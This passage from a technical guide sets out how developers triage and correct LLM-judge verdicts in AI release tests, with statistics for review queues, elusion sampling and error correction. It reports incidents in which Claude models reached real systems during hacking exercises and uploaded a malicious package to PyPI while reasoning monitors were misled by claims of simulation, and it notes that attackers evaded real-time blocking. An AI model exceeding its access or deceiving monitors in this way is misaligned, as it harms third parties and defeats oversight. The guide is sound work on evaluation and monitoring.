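For the refund agent, the other triggers might be:

| Reason | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|
| A violation would be very serious | The agent opens another customer's payment details, even if the judge accepts its excuse |
| Two judges disagree | One judge gives severity 0 and the other gives 2 or 3 |
| The case is unlike the calibration set | The customer writes in Portuguese, and the calibration set has fewer than 30 such transcripts |
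| Context is missing or the test is broken | The refund tool returns an error, or the judge answers "cannot tell" |
| The result is close to a release limit | The limit is 2%, and confirmed violations come to 1.7% |

For the most serious violations, an action that code can detect should trigger the alert, regardless of the judge's verdict. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment had left them connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they would have missed this incident because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation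 and the monitors treated that as true. A program that searches the log for uploads to PyPI doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

The incidents are also a good reason to alert someone as soon as a test breaks. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an alert at the first outside connection could have reached a person in time. Finding the incidents afterwards was much harder. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged.

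Engineers should repair a broken test, but the judge should still assess the transcript. In these incidents the most important evidence was what the models did with a connection they should not have had.

An unreadable verdict is a smaller fault of the same kind. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which describes a way to correct the labels in two logic datasets, puts incorrectly formatted model outputs at the front of the review queue. The model's answers were right in 131 of 243 such outputs, so the bad format gave reviewers almost no clue about whether an answer was right. Running the judge a second time costs less than human review and will often fix the format.

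Nobody knows how often the judge is wrong on unfamiliar cases. Even if 30 similar calibration cases contain no violations, the upper bound from the previous section is 9.5%. With fewer than 30 similar cases, developers can reasonably treat the probability of a violation as at least 10%. They should read a few of the unfamiliar cases before queueing all of them, because a judge can misunderstand an entire type of task, as happened with the hacking benchmark on which two judges flagged almost everything.

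A result close to a release limit is a reason to read more of the run, even though no single transcript triggers this review. In the example of 10,000 transcripts, the confirmed flags alone give a rate of 1.7%, and the violations that the judge missed bring it up to a 2% limit. Reading more flagged transcripts can't show whether the rate is within the limit, so the extra time should go to a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, which the next section covers.

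### The cost rule

All these triggers can fire too often, so developers need a way to decide which cases are worth a reviewer's time. Let p be the probability that a transcript contains a violation, M the cost of missing it and R the cost of a review. Leaving the transcript unread costs p × M on average, and reading it costs R. A review is therefore worthwhile when:

p × M > R, or equivalently p > R ÷ M

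If a miss costs 50 times as much as a review, the break-even probability is 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. This assumes that reviewers recognize every violation they read. If they recognize only 80%, a review prevents an expected loss of 0.8 × p × M, and the break-even probability rises to 2.5%.

In the example, 26% of the flagged transcripts contain a violation, compared with 0.32% of the unflagged ones. With a break-even probability of 2%, people should read the flagged transcripts and skip the rest. The more sensitive setting from the first section found one more violation for every 50 extra transcripts, or 2%, so reading those extra transcripts would exactly break even.

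At 15 minutes per review, 50 reviews take 12.5 hours. That might be a reasonable amount of time to spend catching an invented refund policy, but it is far too little for an attempt to disable a monitoring system. If all 30 missed violations were that serious, reading all 9,340 unflagged transcripts would be worthwhile for a developer willing to spend more than 311 reviews, or about 78 hours of expert time, to catch each one. Many developers would spend that much time to avoid releasing such a model.

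The rule requires p to be a calibrated probability, which a confidence threshold does not, because developers multiply p by a cost. Developers can estimate p from calibration cases in which the judge gave a similar verdict with similar confidence.

### Choosing 320 of 660 flags

Reading the 660 flags at 15 minutes each takes 165 hours. If the reviewers have only 80 hours before the release decision, they can read 320 and must leave 340. Suppose the flags fall into five groups, with the cost of a miss measured in reviews:

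| Flags | Cost of a miss | Probability of a violation | Priority (cost × probability) | Expected violations | Flags reviewed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 serious | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 2 | 40 |
| 120 moderate, likely | 50 | 50% | 25 | 60 | 120 |
| 200 moderate, possible | 50 | 20% | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| 100 minor, likely | 5 | 60% | 3 | 60 | 0 |
| 200 moderate, unlikely | 50 | 4% | 2 | 8 | 0 |

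Every group has a priority above 1, so under the cost rule every flag deserves a review. The reviewers start at the top and run out of time in the third group. Compare this with a queue that puts the most probable violations first:

| | By probability × severity | By probability alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violations found | 94 | 140 |
| Violations left unread | 76 | 30 |
| Serious violations left unread | 0 | 2 |
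| Cost of the unread violations, in reviews | 1,100 | 3,400 |

Ranking by probability finds many more violations, because it starts with minor ones that are easy to confirm. But it never reaches the serious flags, and the violations it misses do about three times as much harm. A team that measures success by the number of confirmed violations will therefore be tempted to use the worse queue.

The result depends on the figure of 1,000, which nobody can know precisely. If the developers had judged that catching a serious violation was worth 100 reviews, the serious flags would have had a priority of 5, and the two groups with priorities of 25 and 10 would have used up all 80 hours. It is safer to read every flag on the most serious criteria first, which takes only 10 hours here, and then rank the rest.

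The 200 flags in the third group all have the same priority, and reviewers have time for 160 of them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), which also tests review queues with a fixed budget, chooses among tied cases at random. If developers do the same here, each flag in the group has an 80% chance of review, and they can use that figure later to estimate how many violations the other 40 contain. If they take the first 160 in the file instead, the 40 left over may all come from the same task.

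Developers should record the 340 unread flags as unresolved, since calling them passes would hide about 76 violations. Reviewers also never see the 30 violations that the judge failed to flag, so about 106 of the run's 200 violations go unread. The first flag below the cutoff has a priority of 10, which means reviewing it would save ten times what the review costs. With flags this valuable still unread, adding reviewers would help much more than improving the ranking. Another 10 hours of review would finish the third group and find about eight violations.

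Transcripts also take different amounts of time to read. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) divide each case's value by the time needed to review it, so a long transcript needs a higher expected benefit to rank as high as a short one. This ranking is a good approximation of the best possible selection, but finding that selection exactly is a harder mathematical problem. Their formula also multiplies the value by how easily a reviewer could fix the error.

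They tested this formula on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with time to review 144. Their queue found about as many wrong answers as one based on risk alone, but the available evidence could correct about 102 of those in their queue, compared with 43 in the other. Their queue also left more error unreviewed than the risk-only queue when they weighted errors by severity, and it included none of the answers that overstated how widely a finding applied. Ranking by fixability makes sense when a reviewer corrects answers before users see them. Release tests should leave fixability out, because a dangerous action matters just as much when nobody can repair it.

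### What false alarms do to reviewers

As the first section showed, even a good judge raises mostly false alarms when violations are rare. In that section's example, where the base rate is 2%, a reviewer confirms about one violation an hour. If the base rate were 0.2%, the same judge would raise 516 flags, and only 17 would be right. Reviewing them would take 129 hours, and a reviewer would confirm about one violation per working day.

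Anthropic's search for the hacking incidents is a more extreme case. The four incidents involved seven runs among about 481 million transcripts. A judge that passed 99.9% of acceptable transcripts would still have wrongly flagged about 481,000.

Much of the evidence on how people react to alerts comes from hospitals, where software warns staff about dangerous drug combinations and abnormal vital signs. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of vital-sign alerts. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Some staff ignored alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and some switched them off. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of warnings about drug interactions, depending on the health system.

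People with a high override rate may still be paying attention. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* points out that many overrides are correct, because clinicians know things that the software doesn't. Responses to valid alerts are more informative. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a study of medication warnings, only 7.3% of alerts were clinically appropriate. Physicians responded wrongly to 6% of all alerts, and nearly two-thirds of those errors involved an appropriate alert, which implies that they mishandled roughly half of the appropriate alerts.

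Transcript reviewers may do better than this, because reading flags is their main task, whereas an alert interrupts a doctor who is busy with a patient. However, at a base rate of 0.2%, the judge's flags would be valid even less often than the medication system's alerts, and reviewers are unlikely to stay equally careful through hundreds of false alarms.

### Reducing the load

Developers can group flags that have the same cause. If a broken tool affects 50 attempts at a task, a reviewer learns very little from reading all 50. A common fault can also hide others. Mohl and colleagues found that software setup problems were so common on CORE-Bench that they obscured other problems, such as commands that timed out. In the hospital research, physicians became especially reluctant to accept repeated alerts.

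Suppose 200 of the 660 flags come from ten repeated causes. Reading three flags from each cause takes 30 reviews instead of 200 and saves more than 42 hours. But even if all three decisions match, up to 63% of the other cases in the group could still be different, by the same upper bound. Grouping is therefore safe only when the shared cause is enough to explain the flag, such as when the same tool returns an identical error message. Reviewers should still read every serious flag separately.

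A second judge can also check the flags. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real violations and dismisses 60% of the false flags, and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's:

| | Real violations | False flags | Total | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Second judge confirms | 153 | 196 | 349 | 44% |
| Second judge dismisses | 17 | 294 | 311 | 5% |

If the developers delete the dismissed flags, review time falls from 165 hours to 87, but they miss 17 violations. If each miss counts as 50 reviews, the misses are equivalent to 850 reviews, far more than the 311 saved. Each dismissed flag still has a 5% chance of containing a violation, above the break-even probability of 2%. The second verdict should therefore move a flag down the queue without removing it. Since actual judges share many of their mistakes, developers should measure these percentages on the calibration set.

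Urgency levels reduce interruptions, though not the number of flags. *On the alert*, a report on a European workshop about prescribing software, lists graded severity among the ways to cut the number of alerts that stop a clinician's work. For a release test, three levels are probably enough:

- **Immediate:** the target model may be affecting a real system. Pause the test and call someone.
- **Before the decision:** the flag could change whether or how the developers release the model. Put it in the ranked queue.
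- **Routine:** the flag concerns a minor fault or a repeated cause. Review it in a batch.

Immediate alerts have to stay rare or people will start ignoring them. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital whose alert system gave staff an average of 48 alerts per patient admission, 92% of which were clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria. The number of alerts fell by 75%, and staff accepted the system more readily.

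### Anthropic's self-assessment method

A model can also help prioritize its own transcripts for review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this to find people who misuse Claude. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, and whether Claude refused it. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more words.

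On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger model, prompted as a classifier, flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%.

These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they are not directly comparable to a sensitivity measured against expert labels. A harmful conversation that both models missed would not lower the 78%. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that Claude learned the task from assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and may have inherited that model's blind spots. It also reports that in a test of four model sizes, the share caught rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, again at a 1% false-positive rate. Small models therefore seem poorly suited to this method.

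Since June 2026, Anthropic has used self-assessment on live conversations, where harmful requests are presumably rare. If the classifier would flag one conversation in 1,000, self-assessment would correctly flag 78 out of 100,000 conversations and wrongly flag 999. The priority score and grouping both help with these false flags. According to 凤凰网, the system groups flags by organization every night and sends accounts with repeated serious flags to the safety team. It found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer this way.

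The method was much less effective when it blocked conversations in real time. The share of attacks that succeeded fell only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which messages the system blocked and try other wordings. Reviewing the flags later avoids giving attackers this feedback.

Relying on the target model's self-assessment is much riskier in a release test, because the test examines that model's own behavior. A model that hides something in its answer could also hide it in its assessment, and most of the judges in the German medical study passed their own answers more often than other judges did. Developers can use a self-assessment to raise a transcript's priority for review, but they should never use it to clear a transcript.

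### The routing rule in pseudocode

The rule below combines the triggers, the cost rule and the queue. It accepts a verdict without review only if no trigger fires and a review would cost more than it saves.

```text
SETTINGS
  threshold[c]     highest uncertainty at which a verdict on criterion c can stand
  miss_cost[c]     cost of missing a violation of c, in minutes of review
  listed_actions   actions that a person must always see
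  budget           minutes of review time, minus a reserve for random checks

FOR each transcript t:
  reasons = none
  value = 0

  IF code finds a listed action in t:
    pause the test and alert the person on call
    add "listed action" to reasons
  IF a tool broke, messages are missing or t shows unexpected network traffic:
    tell the test engineers
    add "broken test" to reasons
  IF the target model's self-assessment reports a problem:
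    add "self-report" to reasons

  FOR each criterion c:
    a = first judge's verdict on t under c
    IF a is unreadable: run the first judge once more
    IF a is still unreadable, or a is "cannot tell":
      add "missing context" to reasons
    IF a is "violation": add "flag" to reasons
    IF the uncertainty of a is above threshold[c]: add "uncertain" to reasons

    IF a is "violation" or c is a serious criterion:
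      b = second judge's verdict on t under c
      IF a and b differ: add "disagreement" to reasons

    p = share of violations among calibration cases like this one
    IF there are fewer than 30 such cases:
      p = the larger of p and 10%
      add "unfamiliar case" to reasons
    value = value + p × miss_cost[c]

IF reasons include "listed action":                 put t in the urgent queue
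  ELSE IF either judge flags t on a serious criterion: put t in the serious queue
  ELSE IF value > minutes needed to read t:           put t in the ordinary queue
  ELSE IF reasons are empty:                          accept the judge's verdicts
  ELSE:                                               mark t "unresolved"

GROUP transcripts in the ordinary queue that have an identical cause:
  keep the one with the highest value and two others chosen at random
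  hold the rest until people have read these three
  IF the three decisions match: apply them to the rest and mark these "by group"
  ELSE: return the rest to the ordinary queue

Reviewers read the whole urgent queue first, whatever the budget, and then the serious queue. The ordinary queue is sorted by value per minute, highest first, with ties in random order, and reviewers read it until the budget runs out. Every unread transcript is marked "unresolved".

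FOR each criterion that has a release limit:
  estimate the violation rate and its margin of error from the random checks
  IF the limit lies within the margin of error:
    read more random transcripts and estimate again
```

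## Finding what the judge missed and correcting the score

Reviewers who read only the flagged transcripts never see the violations the judge missed. In the example of 10,000 transcripts, they could not tell whether the 9,340 unflagged ones contained no violations, 30 or 300. Tests before the run can't determine that number for a new target model, so people have to read a random sample of the transcripts the judge passed.

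### Elusion tests

Lawyers call this an elusion test. In US lawsuits, each side has to hand over the documents relevant to the case, and software helps lawyers find them in collections that can run to millions. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant. Lawyers estimate it from a random sample of the unreviewed documents because relevant documents are often rare. A random sample of the whole collection would then have to be very large to contain enough of them, according to *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* from ACEDS, an association of specialists in this work.

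Suppose reviewers read 300 of the 9,340 unflagged transcripts and find no violations. The one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the violation rate in unflagged transcripts is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%, so up to 93 violations may remain. If 93 remain, the judge caught 170 of 263 violations, a sensitivity of 65%.

A small elusion test can detect a very bad judge, but a clean sample is only weak evidence that the judge is good. If 30 violations remain, as in the example, a random sample of 300 transcripts still has a 38% chance of containing none of them. If the judge had missed 300 violations, the same sample would almost certainly contain at least one.

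Larger samples help slowly. The last two rows below show roughly what developers should expect when the judge has really missed 30:

| Unflagged transcripts read | Violations found | Estimated misses | Upper bound on misses | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 65% |
| 300 | 1 | 31 | 147 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 28 | 72 | 70% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 31 | 53 | 76% |

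At 15 minutes each, 3,000 transcripts take 750 hours, and the developers still could not show that sensitivity is above 80%. (The bound in the last row is slightly too high, because the formula ignores the fact that reviewers have already read a third of the unflagged transcripts.)

Lawyers have often used a sample of 2,399 documents, which gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* calls this "an odd fixation". *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) recommends stating the size of the random sample instead of the margin. This is good advice for release tests too, because the margin assumes the worst case, in which half the documents are relevant. Two percent of 9,340 transcripts is 187, which is more than the number of violations the judge caught. But if 2,399 unflagged transcripts contained no violations, the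 upper bound on misses would be only about 12.

### Violations that reviewers dismiss

An elusion test covers only the outputs that no reviewer has read. A violation can also go uncounted when the judge flags it correctly but a reviewer mistakenly overturns the flag.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* uses an invented collection of 5 million documents to show how much this can matter. Reviewers mark 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and nobody reads the other 4 million. An elusion sample suggests that 80,000 of the unread documents are relevant, so the review seems to have found 250,000 of 330,000, or 76%. Experts then check samples of the documents the reviewers read and find that 10% of those marked relevant are irrelevant, while 40% of those marked irrelevant are relevant. With these errors corrected, the review found 225,000 of 605,000 relevant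 documents, or 37%.

The article also describes a real case from a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. An elusion sample indicated that a review had found 100% of the relevant documents, but an expert who read a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the review had classified each document, estimated 64%. Judges in lawsuits over Uber and over insulin pricing have refused to accept elusion samples alone. The article's author has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but the arithmetic is the same for both sides.

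Some lawyers sample more than the unread documents. Sidley, a law firm, describes a patent dispute over neck-worn fans in which the sample also had to include documents that the company's reviewers had read and rejected. Including rejected items is the better rule for release tests too. If reviewers recognize only 80% of the violations they read, they will confirm 136 of the 170 in the flagged transcripts and dismiss 34. That is more than the 30 the judge missed, and a sample of unflagged transcripts would reveal none of them. A second expert should therefore reread some of the transcripts whose flags were overturned and some whose flags were confirmed.

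Reviewers may also read less carefully, or more leniently, when they know that every transcript has already passed. ACEDS lists this as one reason elusion tests can make a review look better than it is. Developers can avoid this by mixing the random sample into the ordinary review queue without labeling it.

### Weighting what people read

Once reviewers have read both flagged and unflagged transcripts, developers can estimate the violation rate by weighting each reviewed transcript by the inverse of its chance of selection. A transcript with a 10% chance of selection represents ten transcripts, itself and nine like it. With N transcripts in the run, the estimate is:

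estimated rate = (1 ÷ N) × sum of (1 ÷ chance of selection) over all violations found

Suppose the developers think that violations are more common among the unflagged transcripts to which the judge gave severity 1, so they sample those more heavily:

| Group | Transcripts | Read | Weight | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 660 | 660 | 1 | 170 | 170 |
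| Unflagged, severity 1 | 500 | 250 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Unflagged, severity 0 | 8,840 | 884 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,794 | | 181 | 200 |

Without weights, the rate would be 181 out of 1,794, or 10%. With them, it is the correct 2%.

Large weights make the estimate unstable. The single violation in the last group counts as ten, so the estimate would have been 190 if the sample had contained no violations from that group and 210 if it had contained two. If reviewers had read only 88 transcripts in that group, one violation would have counted as about 100.

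Weighting cannot correct for transcripts that had no chance of being selected. In the earlier queue of 660 flags, reviewers never reached the last two groups, so the results give no information about the 300 flags in them. In the group where reviewers read a random 80%, each violation they found counts as 1.25. Developers who want a rate as well as a list of failures should give every transcript some chance of selection, however small, and record that chance before review begins.

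### Correcting the flag rate

Developers can also estimate the violation rate without reading any more of the run, if they already know the judge's error rates. Flags come from violations that the judge catches and from acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags:

flag rate = sensitivity × violation rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − violation rate)

Rogan and Gladen published the solution in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judges. Collecting the terms that contain the violation rate gives:

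violation rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.066 − 0.05) ÷ (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.016 ÷ 0.80, or 2%, which matches the true rate. The flag rate, 6.6%, is more than three times as high.

It works only if the error rates are right. The numerator is the small difference between two similar numbers, the flag rate and the false-flag rate, so a slight error in specificity changes the result a great deal:

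| True specificity | Violation rate implied by the same flags |
|---:|---:|
| 93% | −0.5% |
| 94% | 0.8% |
| 95% | 2.0% |
| 96% | 3.2% |
| 97% | 4.4% |

A negative rate is impossible, so one of the inputs must be wrong. An error in sensitivity affects the corrected rate much less here. The rate would be 2.3% if sensitivity were 75% instead of 85%, and 1.8% if it were 95%.

Few developers know their judge's specificity to within one percentage point. With 300 labeled acceptable outputs, the 95% interval around a specificity of 95% is about 2.5 points either way, which is wide enough to include every specificity in the table. Narrowing the interval to half a point either way would take about 7,300 labeled acceptable outputs.

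Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance for the corrected rate that includes this uncertainty:

variance = [f(1 − f) ÷ n + (1 − r)² × c(1 − c) ÷ m₀ + r² × s(1 − s) ÷ m₁] ÷ (s + c − 1)²

Here f is the flag rate in n transcripts, r the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The experts have labeled m₀ acceptable outputs and m₁ violations. With 300 random labels in the example, the standard error of the corrected rate is 1.6 percentage points, twice the 0.8 points the developers would get if they ignored the judge and counted the violations among those 300 transcripts.

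Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge does better than human labels alone, assuming the judge can score unlimited outputs. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity does better only if the violation rate is between about 6% and 94%. At a violation rate of 2%, sensitivity and specificity would both have to be at least 98.2%. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark. The correction is therefore better suited to common faults than to the rare violations that could stop a release.

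One advantage of the formula is that it takes only the judge's error rates from the calibration set, so the set doesn't need the same base rate as the run. Lee and colleagues simulated calibration sets whose share of correct answers differed from that of the test. Of the estimators they tried, only theirs stayed unbiased. Developers can therefore use a calibration set with extra violations, provided these are as hard to detect as the ones in the run.

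*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this method to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 labeled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these figures to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. To get an interval, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time resampling the 82 papers and drawing new values for the judge's error rates. They resampled whole papers because comments on the same paper are related, and developers should resample whole tasks for the same reason. The whole calculation depends on the assumption, which the researchers state, that the judge's error rates are the same across all the pairs.

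The formula fails when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied judges of agents that handle transactions over several turns, and in one batch the judge reported no failures. This would happen if the target model were perfect or if the judge had no sensitivity. The paper concludes that a rate of 0% from a judge puts no bound on the true rate without independent human labels. It also warns against using the share of kinds of failure the judge caught, about a fifth, in the formula. The formula needs the share of individual failing turns that the judge catches, which could be quite different.

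### Comparing two models

Assuming constant error rates is most dangerous when developers compare target models. In the first section's comparison, the new model's style lowered the judge's specificity to 94% and raised the flag rate to 7.6%, although the violation rate was still 2%. If the developers correct both models' flag rates with the old specificity, they estimate a violation rate of 3.2% for the new model, and the false difference between the models grows from 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points.

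The correction makes this worse because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. In the example, J is 0.80, so errors grow by a quarter, but with a J of 0.2 they would grow fivefold.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the result can even favor the less accurate model. He had judges mark Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology exam questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with one shared calibration set widened the gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49).

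With separate calibration sets, the formula no longer produced a wrong result that was statistically significant, but the interval became too wide to be useful. A different estimator, which uses human labels from each model directly, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. Shared calibration also failed in mathematics, where J was higher and did not differ clearly between the models. The two models were almost equally accurate, yet the corrected results again showed a significant lead for Qwen.

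Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. If the difference is clear, the models can't share a calibration set. Sharing may still be unsafe when the difference is small, as the mathematics result shows, so developers should get separate labels for each target model whenever the comparison could affect a release.

### Combining judge scores with human labels

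The estimator that did best in Fiedler's comparison belongs to the same family as the one that Kim proposes for the two-stage design in the first section. The developers use the transcripts that people labeled to measure how far the judge's average is off:

estimated rate = (1 ÷ N) × [sum of all judge scores + sum over reviewed cases of (human label − judge score) ÷ chance of selection]

Suppose the judge flags 660 of 10,000 transcripts, and people read a random 1,000 of the 10,000. They find that the judge wrongly flagged 49 of those 1,000 and missed 3 violations, so it overcounted by 46. The sample is a tenth of the transcripts, so the estimated overcount for the full set is 46 ÷ 0.1 = 460. Subtracting that from 660 gives an estimated 200 violations, or 2% of the transcripts.

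People measure the judge's errors on the run itself, so the developers don't have to assume that its error rates carry over from an earlier test. Kim calls the estimator doubly robust, which in general means it is valid if either the judge's predictions or each output's chance of being selected for human review is right. Because the developers set those chances themselves, a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

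However, each score should be close to the probability that the transcript contains a violation. Treating every flag as a certain violation gives an estimate with about two and a half times the variance of one based on human labels alone, because most flags are false. The developers would do better to score each flagged transcript as 0.26 and each unflagged one as 0.003, the shares of each group that contain violations.

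Kim's formula for the number of human labels depends on R², the share of the variation in human labels that the judge's scores explain. If n* is the number of labels that the developers would need without a judge, the number they need with one is:

n = N × (1 − R²) ÷ (N ÷ n* − R²)

In the first section's example, 65 human labels and 2,000 judge scores replace 200 human labels. With an R² of 0.70, the formula gives 2,000 × 0.30 ÷ (10 − 0.70), or 64.5. The number of human labels needed, n, never falls below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here, however many more outputs the judge scores. Going from 2,000 judge scores to 2 million would save about five human labels.

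Developers have to estimate R² in a pilot study, and Kim warns that a small pilot can overestimate it. If the true value were 0.50, the 65 labels and 2,000 scores would give an estimate only as precise as one from 126 human labels. Developers can guard against this by planning with a deliberately low value.

Kim also considers having people review more transcripts of the types that the judge scores less reliably. With 500 cases of each type and R² values of 0.8 and 0.3, the best design needs 33 human labels of the first type and 61 of the second. A poor split, 150 and 45, needs more than twice as many labels in total for the same precision. The savings over sampling everything equally are modest, though. They reach 12.9% when the judge is excellent on one type and very poor on the other, but are barely 2% when the gap is moderate.

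### How many labels the judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the target model, no unbiased correction based on uniform random sampling can save more than half of the human labels. This seems to contradict Kim's example, in which the judge saves two-thirds.

The two results use the same mathematics. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can multiply the value of human labels by at most 1 ÷ (1 − R²), which is Kim's minimum in another form. They then prove that R² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the target model succeeds. So for pass/fail verdicts, Kim's savings at an R² of 0.70 are possible only if the judge is right more often than the target model succeeds.

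The judge in the running example is too inaccurate to save many human labels. It is wrong on 5.2% of transcripts, while the target model fails on only 2%, and the judge's R² is about 0.20. Even with judge scores for the whole run, the developers would need about 810 human labels to match the precision of 1,000 human labels without the judge.

Better specificity would help far more than better sensitivity. Raising specificity from 95% to 99.5% would increase R² from 0.20 to 0.65, whereas perfect sensitivity would increase it only to 0.28. A search for serious failures needs high sensitivity more, which is another reason to set the judge's threshold separately for each purpose.

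Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on exam questions and chatbot comparisons. Using a judge saved more than half the labels only when strong models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers increased the savings, but the savings stayed below half when the target model was stronger than the judge. The models they tested are old now, but the limit still applies because it depends on the gap between judge and target, and the target in a release test is often the strongest model the developers have.

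A judge that is weaker than the target model overall can still be better at judging. For example, checking whether an agent looked up a policy before quoting it is much easier than handling an angry customer. Dorner and colleagues list such tasks as an exception, along with tasks for which developers have enough data to train a specialized judge.

Their limit also assumes that people label a uniform random sample. For rare violations, the judge is most useful for choosing what people read. The table compares four ways to use 960 human labels in the example, calculated with the formulas above and a normal approximation:

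| Design | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Corrected flag rate, with 960 random labels for calibration | 1.85 |
| 960 random labels, no judge | 0.89 |
| 960 random labels combined with all judge scores | 0.80 |
| All 660 flags and 300 random unflagged transcripts, weighted | 0.65 |

The last design gives the best estimate of the rate, and it also finds every violation the judge flagged. Its margin of error is only approximate, because 300 unflagged transcripts would contain about one violation on average. An exact bound is safer when the count is this low.

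### Testing against a release limit

Sometimes the developers need only a decision on whether the violation rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that uses a small set of human labels and a large set of judge verdicts. It starts from the assumption that the target model fails too often and passes the model only if the evidence against that assumption is strong. With a limit of 3%, it works as follows:

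1. Estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-flag rate from the human labels. In the example, these are 85% and 5%.
2. Convert the limit into a flag rate. A model that fails in exactly 3% of cases would produce flags in 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.03, or 7.4%, of transcripts.
3. Subtract a safety margin that grows when human labels are few. With 300 random labels and a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model, the margin is about 2.2 points.
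4. Pass the model if its flag rate is below the result, here 5.2%.

The target model in the example fails because its flag rate is 6.6%, even though its true violation rate of 2% is within the limit. A model with no violations would barely pass, because the judge would wrongly flag 5% of its transcripts.

Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition under which their test is more likely to pass a good model than a test that uses only human labels. J² must exceed a measure of the noise from the judge's errors. In the example, J² is 0.64 but would have to be above 2.6, so the condition isn't met. With 2,000 human labels, the test without the judge would pass this model nearly 90% of the time, and the test with the judge about 40% of the time.

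The results are better where failures are common and the judge is good. In simulations with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts, the test with a strong judge beat human labels alone. With the more capable judges, it also did so on datasets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers. Estimators like Kim's usually did even better. None of these methods matched a test given the judge's exact error rates, a difference that Feng and colleagues call the "Oracle Gap". They also warn that their approximation can fail when violations are rare.

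Some of the same researchers tried to make better use of a small number of human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and keeps the error rates within a plausible range computed from the human labels. This adds a little bias but reduces random variation. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all cases alike. A version that sorts cases by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when labels were few. These improvements are useful for tracking quality, but even a small bias that makes a model look safer is harder to accept in a release decision.

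More detailed models of the judge's errors require more data. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) modeled a judge that assessed both whether a system had found the right documents and whether its answer was correct. Their preliminary analysis did not support treating the judge's errors on the two questions as independent. Multiplying corrected results for several criteria from the same run may therefore be misleading.

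For rare and serious violations, the simplest pass/fail test is still the most reliable. People read every flagged transcript and a random sample of the rest, and the developers compare an upper bound on the total number of violations with the limit.

### What to report

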